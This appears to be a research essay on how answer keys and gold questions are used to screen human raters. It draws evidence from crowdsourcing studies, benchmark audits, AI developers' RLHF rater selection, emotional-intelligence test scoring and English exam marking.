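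Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who share information can often recognise gold questions, because a requester has only a limited supply of them. A high score may therefore show only that the rater knew when to be careful. In their experiment, though, workers with this knowledge did not neglect the other items, and the overall quality of the work went up.

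### Different communities, different keys

Whether an answer key rewards judgment also depends on who writes it. Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) asked 72 scholars and 39 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, from 0 to 4, and analysed the 7,921 ratings in *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*.

On 50 pairs of everyday concepts, the crowdworkers' and scholars' average ratings correlated at 0.91, nearly as high as the 0.94 expected between two samples from one community. The two groups still disagreed sharply on a few pairs. The crowdworkers rated "Arafat" and "peace" as almost unrelated, at 0.33 on average, while the scholars' average was 2.38.

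The gap was larger on 150 pairs from history, biology and psychology, where the crowdworkers' averages correlated at only 0.76 with those of scholars in the relevant field. The scholars saw more connections, rating 4% of pairs as completely unrelated, compared with 18% for the crowdworkers. For "sexuality" and "African history", the crowdworkers' average was 0.60 and the scholars' was 2.80, so most members of either group would fail a gold question written by the other.

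The specialists were also more consistent. When the survey repeated a pair from their field, their two ratings differed by 0.26 points on average, compared with 0.54 for the crowdworkers on specialist pairs. This suggests that their disagreements with the crowd's key would have reflected knowledge more than carelessness, though consistency doesn't prove it, and relatedness has no single right answer.

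The choice of answer key also affected how good algorithms appeared. On the same 50 psychology pairs, one leading algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.67 with the crowdworkers' answers, which suggests a fairly good algorithm, but at 0.22 with the psychologists' answers, which suggests a poor one.

All of these differences remained after a gold-question screen. Sen and colleagues included four obvious word pairs, such as "film" and "movie" or "shirt" and "tiger", and excluded people who rated them inaccurately. They calculated that this would catch 94% of people guessing at random. Clear-cut gold questions can evidently remove careless people while leaving real disagreement in the data.

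### How often expert keys are wrong

Tests for AI models, known as *benchmarks*, can be used to estimate key validity. Like gold questions, they have fixed answers, and researchers have recently rechecked many of them.

The lower estimates are around one item in twenty. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language AI model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark items. The share ranged from 0.6% for a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% for a medical one. In one of the larger Arabic benchmarks, about half of the removed items had wrong answers in the key, and the rest had defects in the question or the answer options. The report also cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors.

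The figures are much worse for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

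Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They could confirm only 668 questions as originally written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers, because many revisions affected only the worked solution, and uncertain questions may be sound. Answers that did need correcting were usually plainly wrong, rather than vague or incomplete.

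The faulty keys lowered AI models' scores but barely affected their ranking. All seven models in the main comparison gained between about 8 and 12 points on the corrected exam, and their order stayed the same, apart from two that had been tied, as the formula for independent errors predicts. The order changed on the questions whose text or answer Zhai and colleagues had revised, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. A requester who used a short quiz made up largely of such questions could easily choose the wrong people. The gains may be slightly too large, because AI models helped to check the questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they accepted a model's mistake, other models that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

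When a very able test-taker is marked wrong, the fault may lie in the question or its answer key. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases and the model in eight. On three benchmarks drawn from textbooks, examinations and similar material, only four of 152 supposed failures were the model's fault. In some cases the key and the model were both right but the automatic marking was too rigid. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equal quantity √6P/18.

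On these four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had failed, so, as in discrepant resolution, they could not find mistakes that the model and the key shared. They did not limit their review to failures on two other benchmarks. They checked all 50 questions in a set on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, and found 60% defective, repairing 29 and discarding one. They also reviewed 56 of the 70 advanced problems in CritPt, which covers many areas of physics, because they lacked the staff and expertise to review the rest. The model's reported score on all 70 was 32%. It scored 83% on the 56, before any were repaired, when the physicists graded it against answers they had worked out themselves. They attribute most of that gap to the grading rather than to flawed questions.

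Good raters face the same problem as these models, because the more accurate a rater is, the larger the share of that rater's misses that come from errors in the key. Let p be the probability that the rater is right and q the probability that the key is right. On yes/no questions with independent errors, a miss happens when the rater is right and the key is wrong, with probability p(1 − q), or when the rater is wrong and the key is right, with probability (1 − p)q. The table shows the share of all misses in which the rater is right.

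| Rater's accuracy | Key right 95% of the time | Key right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 32% | 61% |
| 95% | 50% | 77% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% |

A requester who treats every miss as the rater's error will therefore be wrong most often about the best people.

Ordinary gold questions are probably more reliable than these benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case because it accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a good model will seem to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Answer keys for gold questions about faces or shopping searches are much easier to get right. The benchmarks' higher error rates are more relevant when a requester hires specialists to judge medicine or physics, where skilled dissent is also most valuable.

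Some expert keys contain systematic mistakes that raters could easily make too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals from models' answers to direct experts to suspicious questions, which led an expert to find 16 invalid questions that an earlier round of corrections had missed. Many of the wrong keys involved values that change by a constant percentage, such as a machine that loses 10% of its value each year. The keys treated the loss as a fixed amount, so a $1,000 machine would be worth $800 after two years instead of the correct $810.

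## What AI developers' records of rater screening show

Many AI developers rely on raters for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare a language model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Screening raters therefore influences how the language model behaves.

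Between 2020 and 2023, several developers described how they chose these raters and how often the raters agreed with the developers' own researchers. OpenAI also reported figures for people it had not screened.

### OpenAI's summarization project

OpenAI hired labelers for its 2020 summarization project through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies. In an initial paid training round, they all compared summaries from the same set. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only those who met the minimum for speed and agreement, and fired the lowest performers as the project went on.

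On summaries from one of the project's models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance. But because researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons, one researcher's answers wouldn't make a very reliable answer key.

If every comparison has a right answer and everyone's errors are independent, the formula for agreement between two raters implies that the researchers are 84% accurate and the labelers 90%. The labelers would be better judges than the people who tested them, and a labeler who was always right would match a researcher only 84% of the time. However, the training had shown labelers how the researchers decided. If they also learned some of the researchers' mistakes, their true accuracy could be well below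 90%.

Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Without discussion, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Discussion can correct mistakes, for example when one person points out a detail the other missed. It can also end a disagreement about taste because one person gives way. Either would raise agreement, so an answer key that a team has discussed may look much more certain than the individual judgments behind it.

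When OpenAI took the most common answer of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, so some of the labelers' disagreement with them was noise that averaged out. But if each labeler's departures from the researchers' answers had been independent, the three-person vote would have reached 81%. The shortfall suggests that disagreement was concentrated on certain comparisons. Some of these were probably so close that labelers chose almost at random, and on others most labelers may have preferred the summary that the researchers rejected.

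OpenAI also found that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not improve its reward model. Its attempts to filter the data generally made the model less accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence from any developer that raters with low agreement can still provide useful information.

The finding doesn't show that these workers were skilled dissenters, because removing people also removes data, and that loss may have cancelled out an improvement in quality. These workers had also passed the entry screen, so the finding can't be extended to those who failed it.

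### InstructGPT's unscreened labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often the results matched their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

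OpenAI hired a second group of labelers through the same companies without giving them a screening test, and kept their ratings out of the training data. The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, with margins of error of about 1.5 points.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that agreement tests simply select for conformity. If the screened raters all thought like the researchers, they should also have agreed with one another more often than the other group did, but their rate was not higher.

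The figures don't rule out conformity, however, because labelers can agree with each other without agreeing with the researchers. Suppose each judgment is a choice between two answers. If screened labelers each match the researchers 84% of the time, and depart from them independently of one another, they will match each other 73% of the time. Suppose also that unscreened labelers pick the longer answer 87% of the time, whatever its quality, while the researchers prefer the longer answer 60% of the time. The unscreened labelers will then match each other 77% of the time but the researchers only 57% of the time. These invented figures reproduce both of OpenAI's rates of agreement between labelers, even though the screened labelers are much closer to the researchers.

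More ordinary explanations are also possible. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, and it wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups. Either could have lowered agreement among the screened labelers. The two groups of labelers may also have rated different mixes of answers, and in the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. Or the cutoffs may have been too soft to make much difference, since two people who each score 75% on a yes/no test can disagree on half of the questions.

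The unscreened labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models had not simply overfitted to the training labelers' preferences. This is good evidence that the screen did not create InstructGPT's advantage. But labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, an advantage so large that most groups of raters would probably have noticed it. A conformity effect should be easier to find on requests where people disagree about what the model should do, which Ouyang and colleagues say need more study.

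"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes fitting the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Choosing labelers who agree with the researchers is reasonable for that purpose. It becomes a problem if someone later treats the labelers' approval as an independent check on the researchers' judgment.

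### Anthropic's choice to select on writing

When Anthropic trained an assistant in 2022, its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. On Mechanical Turk, they looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and decided whom to keep mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

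On about 320 comparisons, these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap between this and OpenAI's 77% to screening. Anthropic's workers chose between replies in open-ended conversations, where two people can reasonably want different things. The researchers also suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample.

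The ratings were still useful despite the low agreement. The largest reward model that Anthropic trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Learning from many people's answers probably cancelled out some of their individual noise, much as with OpenAI's three-person vote. On a separate set of comparisons testing for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the reward model was right 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people.

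Averaging can't remove its worst mistakes, however. In three cases it confidently rated a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Adding more workers does not help if most of them fail to check the links.

This is a good argument for gold questions. A test item with a dead link would have identified the workers who checked links, provided the person who wrote the answer key had also clicked on it. Selecting raters for good writing may not identify these workers at all, since a fluent writer can be as easily impressed by a fluent answer as anyone else.

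### Meta's pass marks

Meta used a series of tests to choose raters for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. The tests covered grammar, reading, writing and understanding of Meta's guidelines. One required 80% agreement with Meta's answers. In another, candidates graded and ranked answers to prompts and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

A pass therefore required at least 27 matches, or 87%, the same pass mark used in the earlier quiz calculations. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and someone who matches the key at that rate has about a 5% chance of passing. After discussion the researchers agreed 95% of the time, a rate that gives about a 98% chance. If Meta's questions were as debatable as OpenAI's comparisons, most of Meta's own staff would have failed a test with a colleague's answers as the key, unless they had discussed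 the questions beforehand.

Meta may well have chosen clearer questions, but the test would then reveal less about how candidates handle close decisions. Those became more common as Llama 2 improved, with raters more often marking the better answer as only negligibly better or saying they were unsure. One of Meta's reward models predicted raters' choices for 79% of the pairs in which they considered one answer significantly better, but for only 55% of the pairs with a negligible difference. A gold question from the second group would therefore score candidates almost at random.

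It is also unclear how many of Meta's raters took these tests. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers have disclosed about their use of human feedback, notes that the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. The people who made Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons may have been screened differently.

### How BeaverTails raised agreement

The most detailed record of agreement changing over time comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset from Peking University with 333,963 judgments of whether a chatbot's answer to a risky question was safe. A contractor hired 70 raters from a pool of about 200, requiring candidates to score at least 90% on a test marked against the research team's answers. The contractor's inspectors checked each batch of work and sent it to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% and accepted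 the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample.

The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Agreement started between 60% and 70% and rose to between 88% and 92% over two months.

Every rater had matched the researchers on at least 90% of the entry test, yet their early work matched on less than 70%. Lucky passes can't explain much of this drop. If every candidate had truly matched the researchers 65% of the time, only about 1% would have got 18 or more right on a 20-question test, but the contractor hired about a third of the pool. The test questions were probably clearer than the real work, or covered different matters. Ji and colleagues trace many of the early disagreements to two contested issues: whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control.

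Part of the later rise came from a change in the task. Raters originally judged an answer's overall safety and ranked it against other answers in a single step. The researchers split this into two stages, the first of which asked about 14 specific kinds of harm. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Narrower questions can help people judge more carefully, but they can also raise chance agreement when the answer is usually "no". The researchers reported simple percentages, which don't correct for chance agreement as kappa does.

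Raters also had to learn the team's conventions. In one example from the guidelines, a chatbot asked what happened on January 6th describes an election in Ukraine. The guidelines class the answer as safe because the mistake doesn't concern safety, law or morality. They also list encouraging people to join demonstrations under violence and incitement to crime. A rater who considered the false history harmful, or a peaceful demonstration harmless, would have to abandon that view to match the key. Matching the key makes ratings more consistent, which may be what the requester needs, but it is a poor measure of whether a rater's judgment has improved.

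The contractor's inspectors may also have contributed to the rise. They reviewed the work before the researchers saw it, so they could learn what the researchers would reject. Some of the rise may therefore reflect what the inspectors learned rather than a change in how raters judged.

Agreement rates in the finished dataset also cast doubt on how far the raters came to share the researchers' preferences. Raters agreed with each other 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Two people who each match the same answer key 90% of the time must match each other at least 80% of the time, because between them they depart from the key on at most 20% of the items. Agreement on the safety labels meets this minimum, but agreement on the preferences is almost 20 points below it.

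The 90% figure may therefore have applied mainly to safety labels. Alternatively, researchers reviewing finished work may have accepted many preferences they would not have chosen themselves. A researcher who checks whether a rater's answer is reasonable will record agreement more often than one who answers first and then compares. The second explanation would be better for skilled raters who disagreed with the researchers, because the review would have accepted reasonable differences that a fixed answer key would have counted as errors.

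Ji and colleagues did not aim for complete agreement because they considered it unrealistic and too expensive for the contractor, and feared it would introduce more of the research team's biases into the data. They recognised the risk of conformity, but their figures do not show that 90% was low enough to avoid it.

### What developers disclose now

Developers have since published much less about how they choose raters. Chalkidis examined documents on six language model families from five companies, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. One of the survey's ten questions was how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters.

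| Model family | Early disclosures about choosing raters | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Tests of agreement and writing | Nothing further from GPT-4 on |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Selection without an agreement filter | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Several tests, including agreement with Meta's criteria | Nothing further |
| Gemini (Google) | Attention to diversity in some projects, but no details of screening | Nothing further |
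| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the lack of disclosure besides commercial secrecy. Developers now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. The lack of disclosure therefore doesn't show whether agreement tests have become more or less common, but it prevents anyone outside these companies from repeating even the limited comparisons that the records from 2020 to 2023 allow.

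Academic papers give a partial view of more recent practice. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts. It checked each paper for 20 details that a reader would need to judge or repeat the evaluation, and counted any mention, however brief. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer.

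| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 77% |
| A figure for agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% |
| Any procedure to ensure good ratings | 22% |
| Who was allowed to take part | 14% |
| Any filtering of the ratings | 6% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely use quality control. This conclusion may be too strong, because it rests on what papers reported, and a team can screen its raters without mentioning it. Many of the evaluations were also small. The most common number of raters was three, and some raters were students or the papers' own authors, so a formal pass mark would often have been unnecessary. Still, given what the papers report, readers usually can't tell whether the raters' agreement came from the texts, from training or from a screen.

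Mei and colleagues' own method is a well-documented recent example of qualification by agreement. Three contributors trained for three weeks before they coded papers alone. They each coded ten papers, compared their answers with those of the two lead authors, discussed the differences, and then coded five more. Agreement had reached 73% by the time they began independent work. The passage Mei and colleagues offer other researchers as a model for reporting also mentions an agreement threshold.

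This process was less one-sided than an automatic quiz because the lead authors refined any definition that the discussions showed was ambiguous. Disagreement could therefore change the standard as well as the rater, as it did when the BeaverTails researchers redesigned their task.

### Raters' own accounts

Raters' own views are mostly missing from these records, although several projects gave raters ways to object. In the summarization project, OpenAI ran a shared chat room and office hours, and researchers occasionally held video calls with labelers to discuss disagreements. Anthropic invited its selected workers to a chat channel. When workers there pointed out that one version of the task was slower, Anthropic raised the pay. The BeaverTails researchers had no direct contact with raters and received their questions through the contractor.

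Since 2023, journalists have reported on the outsourcing of this kind of work, mainly to poorer countries. Chalkidis cites several of these reports and criticises developers for not mentioning the workers in the developers' own documents. Chalkidis also argues that raters have considerable discretion once they pass a screen, but that guidelines and training strongly shape how they use it. This reading of the documents is plausible, but the survey did not measure how raters' answers changed.

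OpenAI surveyed the InstructGPT labelers, and 19 of about 40 replied. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 17 considered the pay fair, and 18 found the task enjoyable and engaging. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, which makes the answers more credible. But everyone who replied had passed the screen, and people who thought the researchers' standards were mistaken were less likely to be among them. The five published questions covered clarity, enjoyment, repetitiveness, pay and overall satisfaction, and none was about whether labelers had ever given an answer they thought was wrong because they expected the researchers to want it.

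## Agreement scoring in psychological tests, exam marking and expert judgment

Psychologists, exam boards and forecasting researchers also score people by how closely their answers match someone else's. Some can check the results against outside facts, such as students' grades in other subjects or later cancer diagnoses. AI developers have published few such checks.

### Scoring emotional intelligence by popularity

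The best-known test of emotional intelligence, the skill of recognising emotions and reasoning about them, is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). It asks questions such as how much happiness a face in a photograph expresses. Barchard and Russell (2006), in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, explain why it is hard to write an answer key for such a test. Experts on facial expressions disagree with one another, researchers haven't agreed on who reads faces well, and the test-maker may never have asked the person in the photograph what they felt. Many test-makers therefore use *consensus scoring*, which builds the key from the answers of a large reference group. Unlike cultural consensus theory, consensus scoring doesn't give more weight to the most competent people.

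In Barchard and Russell's example, people choose which of four emotions a face shows. *Proportion scoring* gives each answer a score equal to the share of the reference group that chose it. *Mode scoring* gives one point for the most popular answer and nothing for the others.

| Answer | Share of reference group | Proportion score | Mode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sad | 60% | 0.60 | 1 |
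| Scared | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Angry | 15% | 0.15 | 0 |

Under both methods, nobody can outscore a person who gives the most popular answer every time. If the person in the photograph was scared, the people who noticed score 0.20 or nothing. Fake smiles are a realistic case, because hardly anyone except a small group of experts can spot them. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) argues that an emotionally intelligent person should be among those few, so a key based on the majority answer would penalise the skill the test is meant to measure.

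A gold question with one accepted answer works like mode scoring, except that the requester's answer takes the place of the most popular one.

### How mode scoring penalises smaller groups

Barchard and Russell prove that mode scoring is biased against smaller groups within the reference group. A group's average score on an item is the share of its members who gave the keyed answer, so it is highest when the key is its members' most common answer. If two groups differ in their most common answer, the larger group's usually becomes the key. Only the smaller group then loses points, and its losses add up over many items. Barchard and Russell point out that this is absurd when the smaller group consists of experts.

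They prefer proportion scoring, which doesn't always lower the smaller group's score. Suppose 50% of a group choose the first answer, 25% the second and 12.5% each of the other two. The group averages 0.344 when scored against its own answers, but 0.375 when scored against those of another group that splits evenly between the first two.

However, group size still affects proportion scores. Let a and b be the shares of two groups that choose a given answer, and let w be the first group's share of the reference group. The first group's lead in average score then grows with w at the rate

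Σ(a − b)²

where the sum runs over all the answers. This can't be negative, so whenever two groups answer differently, enlarging one of them improves its score relative to the other's.

In a simple case, the majority makes up 80% of the reference group. Given two possible answers, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority choose the first.

| | Majority's average | Minority's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
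| Mode scoring | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Proportion scoring | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The two groups are mirror images, so the gap comes entirely from their sizes. Proportion scoring shrinks the gap by giving the divided item little weight. On that item, the popular answer earns 0.56 and the other earns 0.44, a difference of 0.12. On an item that splits the reference group 95 to 5, the difference would be 0.90. A requester who had several people answer each gold question could score raters the same way, and missing a question that divided the team would then lower a rater's score very little.

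This protection fails when each group is nearly unanimous. If everyone in the majority gives one answer and everyone in the minority gives the other, the majority averages 0.80 and the minority 0.20. Barchard and Russell expect such splits mostly in tests of values and beliefs, and rarely in tests of ability. Ratings of whether a chatbot's answer is harmful may depend on the rater's values and beliefs as well as ability.

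Test-makers could instead score each group against its own key, but this assumes that all groups are equally knowledgeable, which is wrong if one group consists of experts. Using separate keys may also be illegal when the scores affect hiring or promotion. A key from a large panel of experts avoids some of these problems, but it would still favour the larger faction among the experts.

### When experts and the public agree

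Expert scoring keys often give similar results to keys based on the general public's answers. Barchard and Russell cite 2004 work by Legree and colleagues, who discussed expert keys for tests of emotional intelligence, driving skill, general intelligence and military leadership. Scores from these keys correlated moderately to highly with scores from the public's keys.

Fiori and colleagues found the same for the MSCEIT, using the answers of 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. Across the test's main parts, scores from the two keys correlated between 0.94 and 0.99. A requester who can't afford experts may therefore get nearly the same ranking from a large group of ordinary people.

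Experts and the public can disagree on individual questions even when their answers correlate highly overall. For 12 of the 141 items, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A short quiz that included several of those items would rank people very differently depending on who wrote the key.

The high agreement may also come partly from the choice of items. In an earlier version of the test, the two keys correlated at only 0.26. Fiori and colleagues suspect that the test's developers then changed the items until experts and the public agreed, perhaps lowering quality. They recommend including some items on which the two groups disagree. Without such items, experts have little opportunity to show that they know more than most people.

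Fiori and colleagues also used *item response theory*, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, to estimate how much information each item provides about people at different levels of ability. The test was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the average, roughly the lowest sixth. Average and highly able people mostly gave the same answers, so the test hardly distinguished between them. Fiori and colleagues conclude that the test suits clinical groups with low emotional intelligence but may not identify the best candidates in recruitment.

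Their analysis suggests that a score based on agreement, such as one from a quiz of easy gold questions, can help find people who lack a skill and still be nearly useless for choosing among people who have it. It doesn't show that the top scorers were conformists, because it estimated ability from the same expert-keyed answers. A person who saw through fake smiles might therefore have received a lower estimate.

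Consensus scoring also mixes ability with severity. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier criticism that people's ratings differ in their average level, their spread and their pattern across items. Only the pattern reflects ability, but all three affect proportion scores. Someone who recognises exactly which faces look happier but rates every face a point too low will keep giving less popular answers. In three samples totalling 2,303 people, Fontaine and colleagues separated ability from the habits of giving high ratings and of giving extreme ones.

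### The case for demonstrably correct answers

The MSCEIT's scoring method has changed twice. The test's developers first defended scoring by the majority's answers, arguing that emotional expressions had evolved and people in general could therefore recognise them. They later recommended a vote among experts who had each chosen answers alone. In 2025, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues argued in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* for *veridical scoring*, in which the key has to rest on research findings.

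For the new test, eight psychologists who had published on emotions received manuals summarising the relevant research, 12 to 22 pages for each part of the test. They judged whether each answer to 159 items deserved full credit, partial credit or none, then discussed their disagreements. The panel dropped six items that still seemed faulty after a pilot study.

This is clearly better than a vote, because the panel had to consult evidence and a member who knew something the others had missed could tell them. But the key is still what eight people agreed on, and research on emotions is less conclusive than a biopsy. Removing disputed items also makes the key less likely to be wrong, but excludes some of the questions on which the ablest people might stand out. The new test still measures low scorers more precisely than high scorers, though Mayer and colleagues tried to correct this. On its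 scale, where the average is 100, a score of 85 has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and a score of 130 has one of about 15.

Mayer and colleagues found that the items based on short videos were too easy, so they stopped giving credit for answers that the panel had considered partly right. This made the items harder, but only by failing people who had given a defensible second-best answer, so requesters should be wary of copying the change.

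Two of their other procedures would suit gold questions well. On the items about faces, they adjusted each person's answers for that person's usual position on the scale, which removes some of the effect of severity. They also looked for items that worked differently for women and men or for different ethnic groups. They flagged 12 of 107 items, and a fairness committee recommended removing six. A requester could likewise look for gold questions that one group of raters misses more often than the group's other answers would predict. This check wouldn't find a bias that ran through the whole quiz, because the group's other answers would be affected too.

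### Examiners and the definitive mark

Exam boards in England monitor examiners much as Appen monitors raters. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the exam regulator Ofqual, describes the system. Senior examiners mark some students' answers in advance and agree a *definitive mark* for each. The board then slips these answers, known as *seeds*, into examiners' ordinary work, typically as about 5% of the total. An examiner whose marks stray too far from the definitive ones may receive guidance, retrain or have to stop marking.

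Unlike most gold questions, seeds allow a margin of tolerance. If the definitive mark for an essay is 14 out of 20 and the tolerance is two marks, an examiner who gives it a 12 can carry on marking. The system therefore accepts examiners who are slightly harsh or lenient, whereas a test of exact agreement would often fail them.

Some boards also use a check that needs no definitive mark. Two examiners, paired at random, mark the same long answer without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the student gets the higher mark if the two marks are close enough. Another version pairs an examiner with a senior colleague and always uses the senior colleague's mark.

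Rhead and colleagues used the marking of the summer 2017 exams to estimate how likely students were to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one step of the definitive one was above 0.95 in every subject.

The English figure doesn't mean that examiners were wrong 48% of the time. Rhead and colleagues point out that an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, although the boards' systems record only one. They also say that the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners choose a different one, and warn that a board could make its figures look better by choosing answers that are easy to mark. A requester can do the same by leaving difficult rows out of the quiz.

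### Errors and legitimate differences

A framework by Black and Newton (2016) divides disagreements between examiners into four types, two of which are not errors at all.

| Type | What happens | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | The examiner skips a page or applies the wrong mark scheme | Yes |
| Attentional error | The examiner misreads a word or enters the wrong mark | Yes |
| Inferential uncertainty | The answer leaves it unclear what the student meant | No |
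| Definitional uncertainty | The mark scheme doesn't settle what counts as a good answer | No |

In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues tested the framework on biology and English language exams. They had groups of experienced examiners mark the same scripts, then met each group to discuss answers that had received conflicting marks. All 64 biology answers and all the English answers fitted at least one of the four types. Most of the biology cases involved uncertainty about what the student meant, and most of the English ones involved uncertainty about what counts as quality.

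Real errors were common too. For 21 of the 64 biology answers, at least one examiner gave a mark that clearly broke the mark scheme. Morin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult answers, so neither finding shows how often examiners disagree for good reason in ordinary marking. The most senior examiner in each group also helped decide which marks were acceptable, so the distinction between an error and a legitimate difference still depended partly on the person who set the standard.

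Morin and colleagues could separate the four types only because they asked examiners to explain their marks. A requester who asked failed applicants to explain a few of their answers could learn whether they had failed because of a misread word or a reasonable interpretation.

### One senior examiner or several junior ones

In the usual system, the exam board assumes that a junior examiner who disagrees with the definitive mark is wrong. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested this assumption using 10,786 seed scripts from 724 exam papers. For each paper, Benton compared how well the definitive marks and the average of the junior examiners' marks matched the students' results in their other exams.

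| Subjects | Papers | Correlation of definitive mark with other results | Correlation of average junior mark with other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 302 | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern foreign languages | 33 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Others, including humanities | 389 | 0.744 | 0.771 |

The junior examiners' average did slightly better than the definitive mark in every group of subjects. A single junior examiner did noticeably worse than the definitive mark, two together did almost as well, and three or more did better. Senior examiners are therefore very good markers, each as good as the average of between two and three juniors, and it is reasonable to use their marks to test new examiners. But the examiners who take the test can, as a group, mark better than the senior examiner who set the correct marks.

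The junior average included marks from examiners whom the boards later stopped from marking. Answers from such people are usually missing from AI rating data. Benton didn't analyse these examiners separately, so the result doesn't show whether their marks improved the average or did too little damage to matter. The boards keep the marks, so a researcher could check.

Junior examiners may be more influenced by signs of a student's general ability. Benton dismisses this possibility as fanciful, but it deserves more weight. An examiner who rewarded fluent prose over historical knowledge would give marks that predict results in other essay subjects quite well. Fluent prose probably earns the most marks in subjects outside science, mathematics and languages, which is also where the juniors' advantage was largest. Benton's simpler explanation, that averaging removes individual mistakes, would produce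 the same pattern, so these correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

When many junior examiners disagree with a definitive mark, boards currently ask the principal examiner to review it. Benton reports that principal examiners can be unwilling to change their minds, and proposes letting boards replace the mark with the juniors' average without the principal examiner's consent. Appen's appeals have the same weakness, because the requester has the final say.

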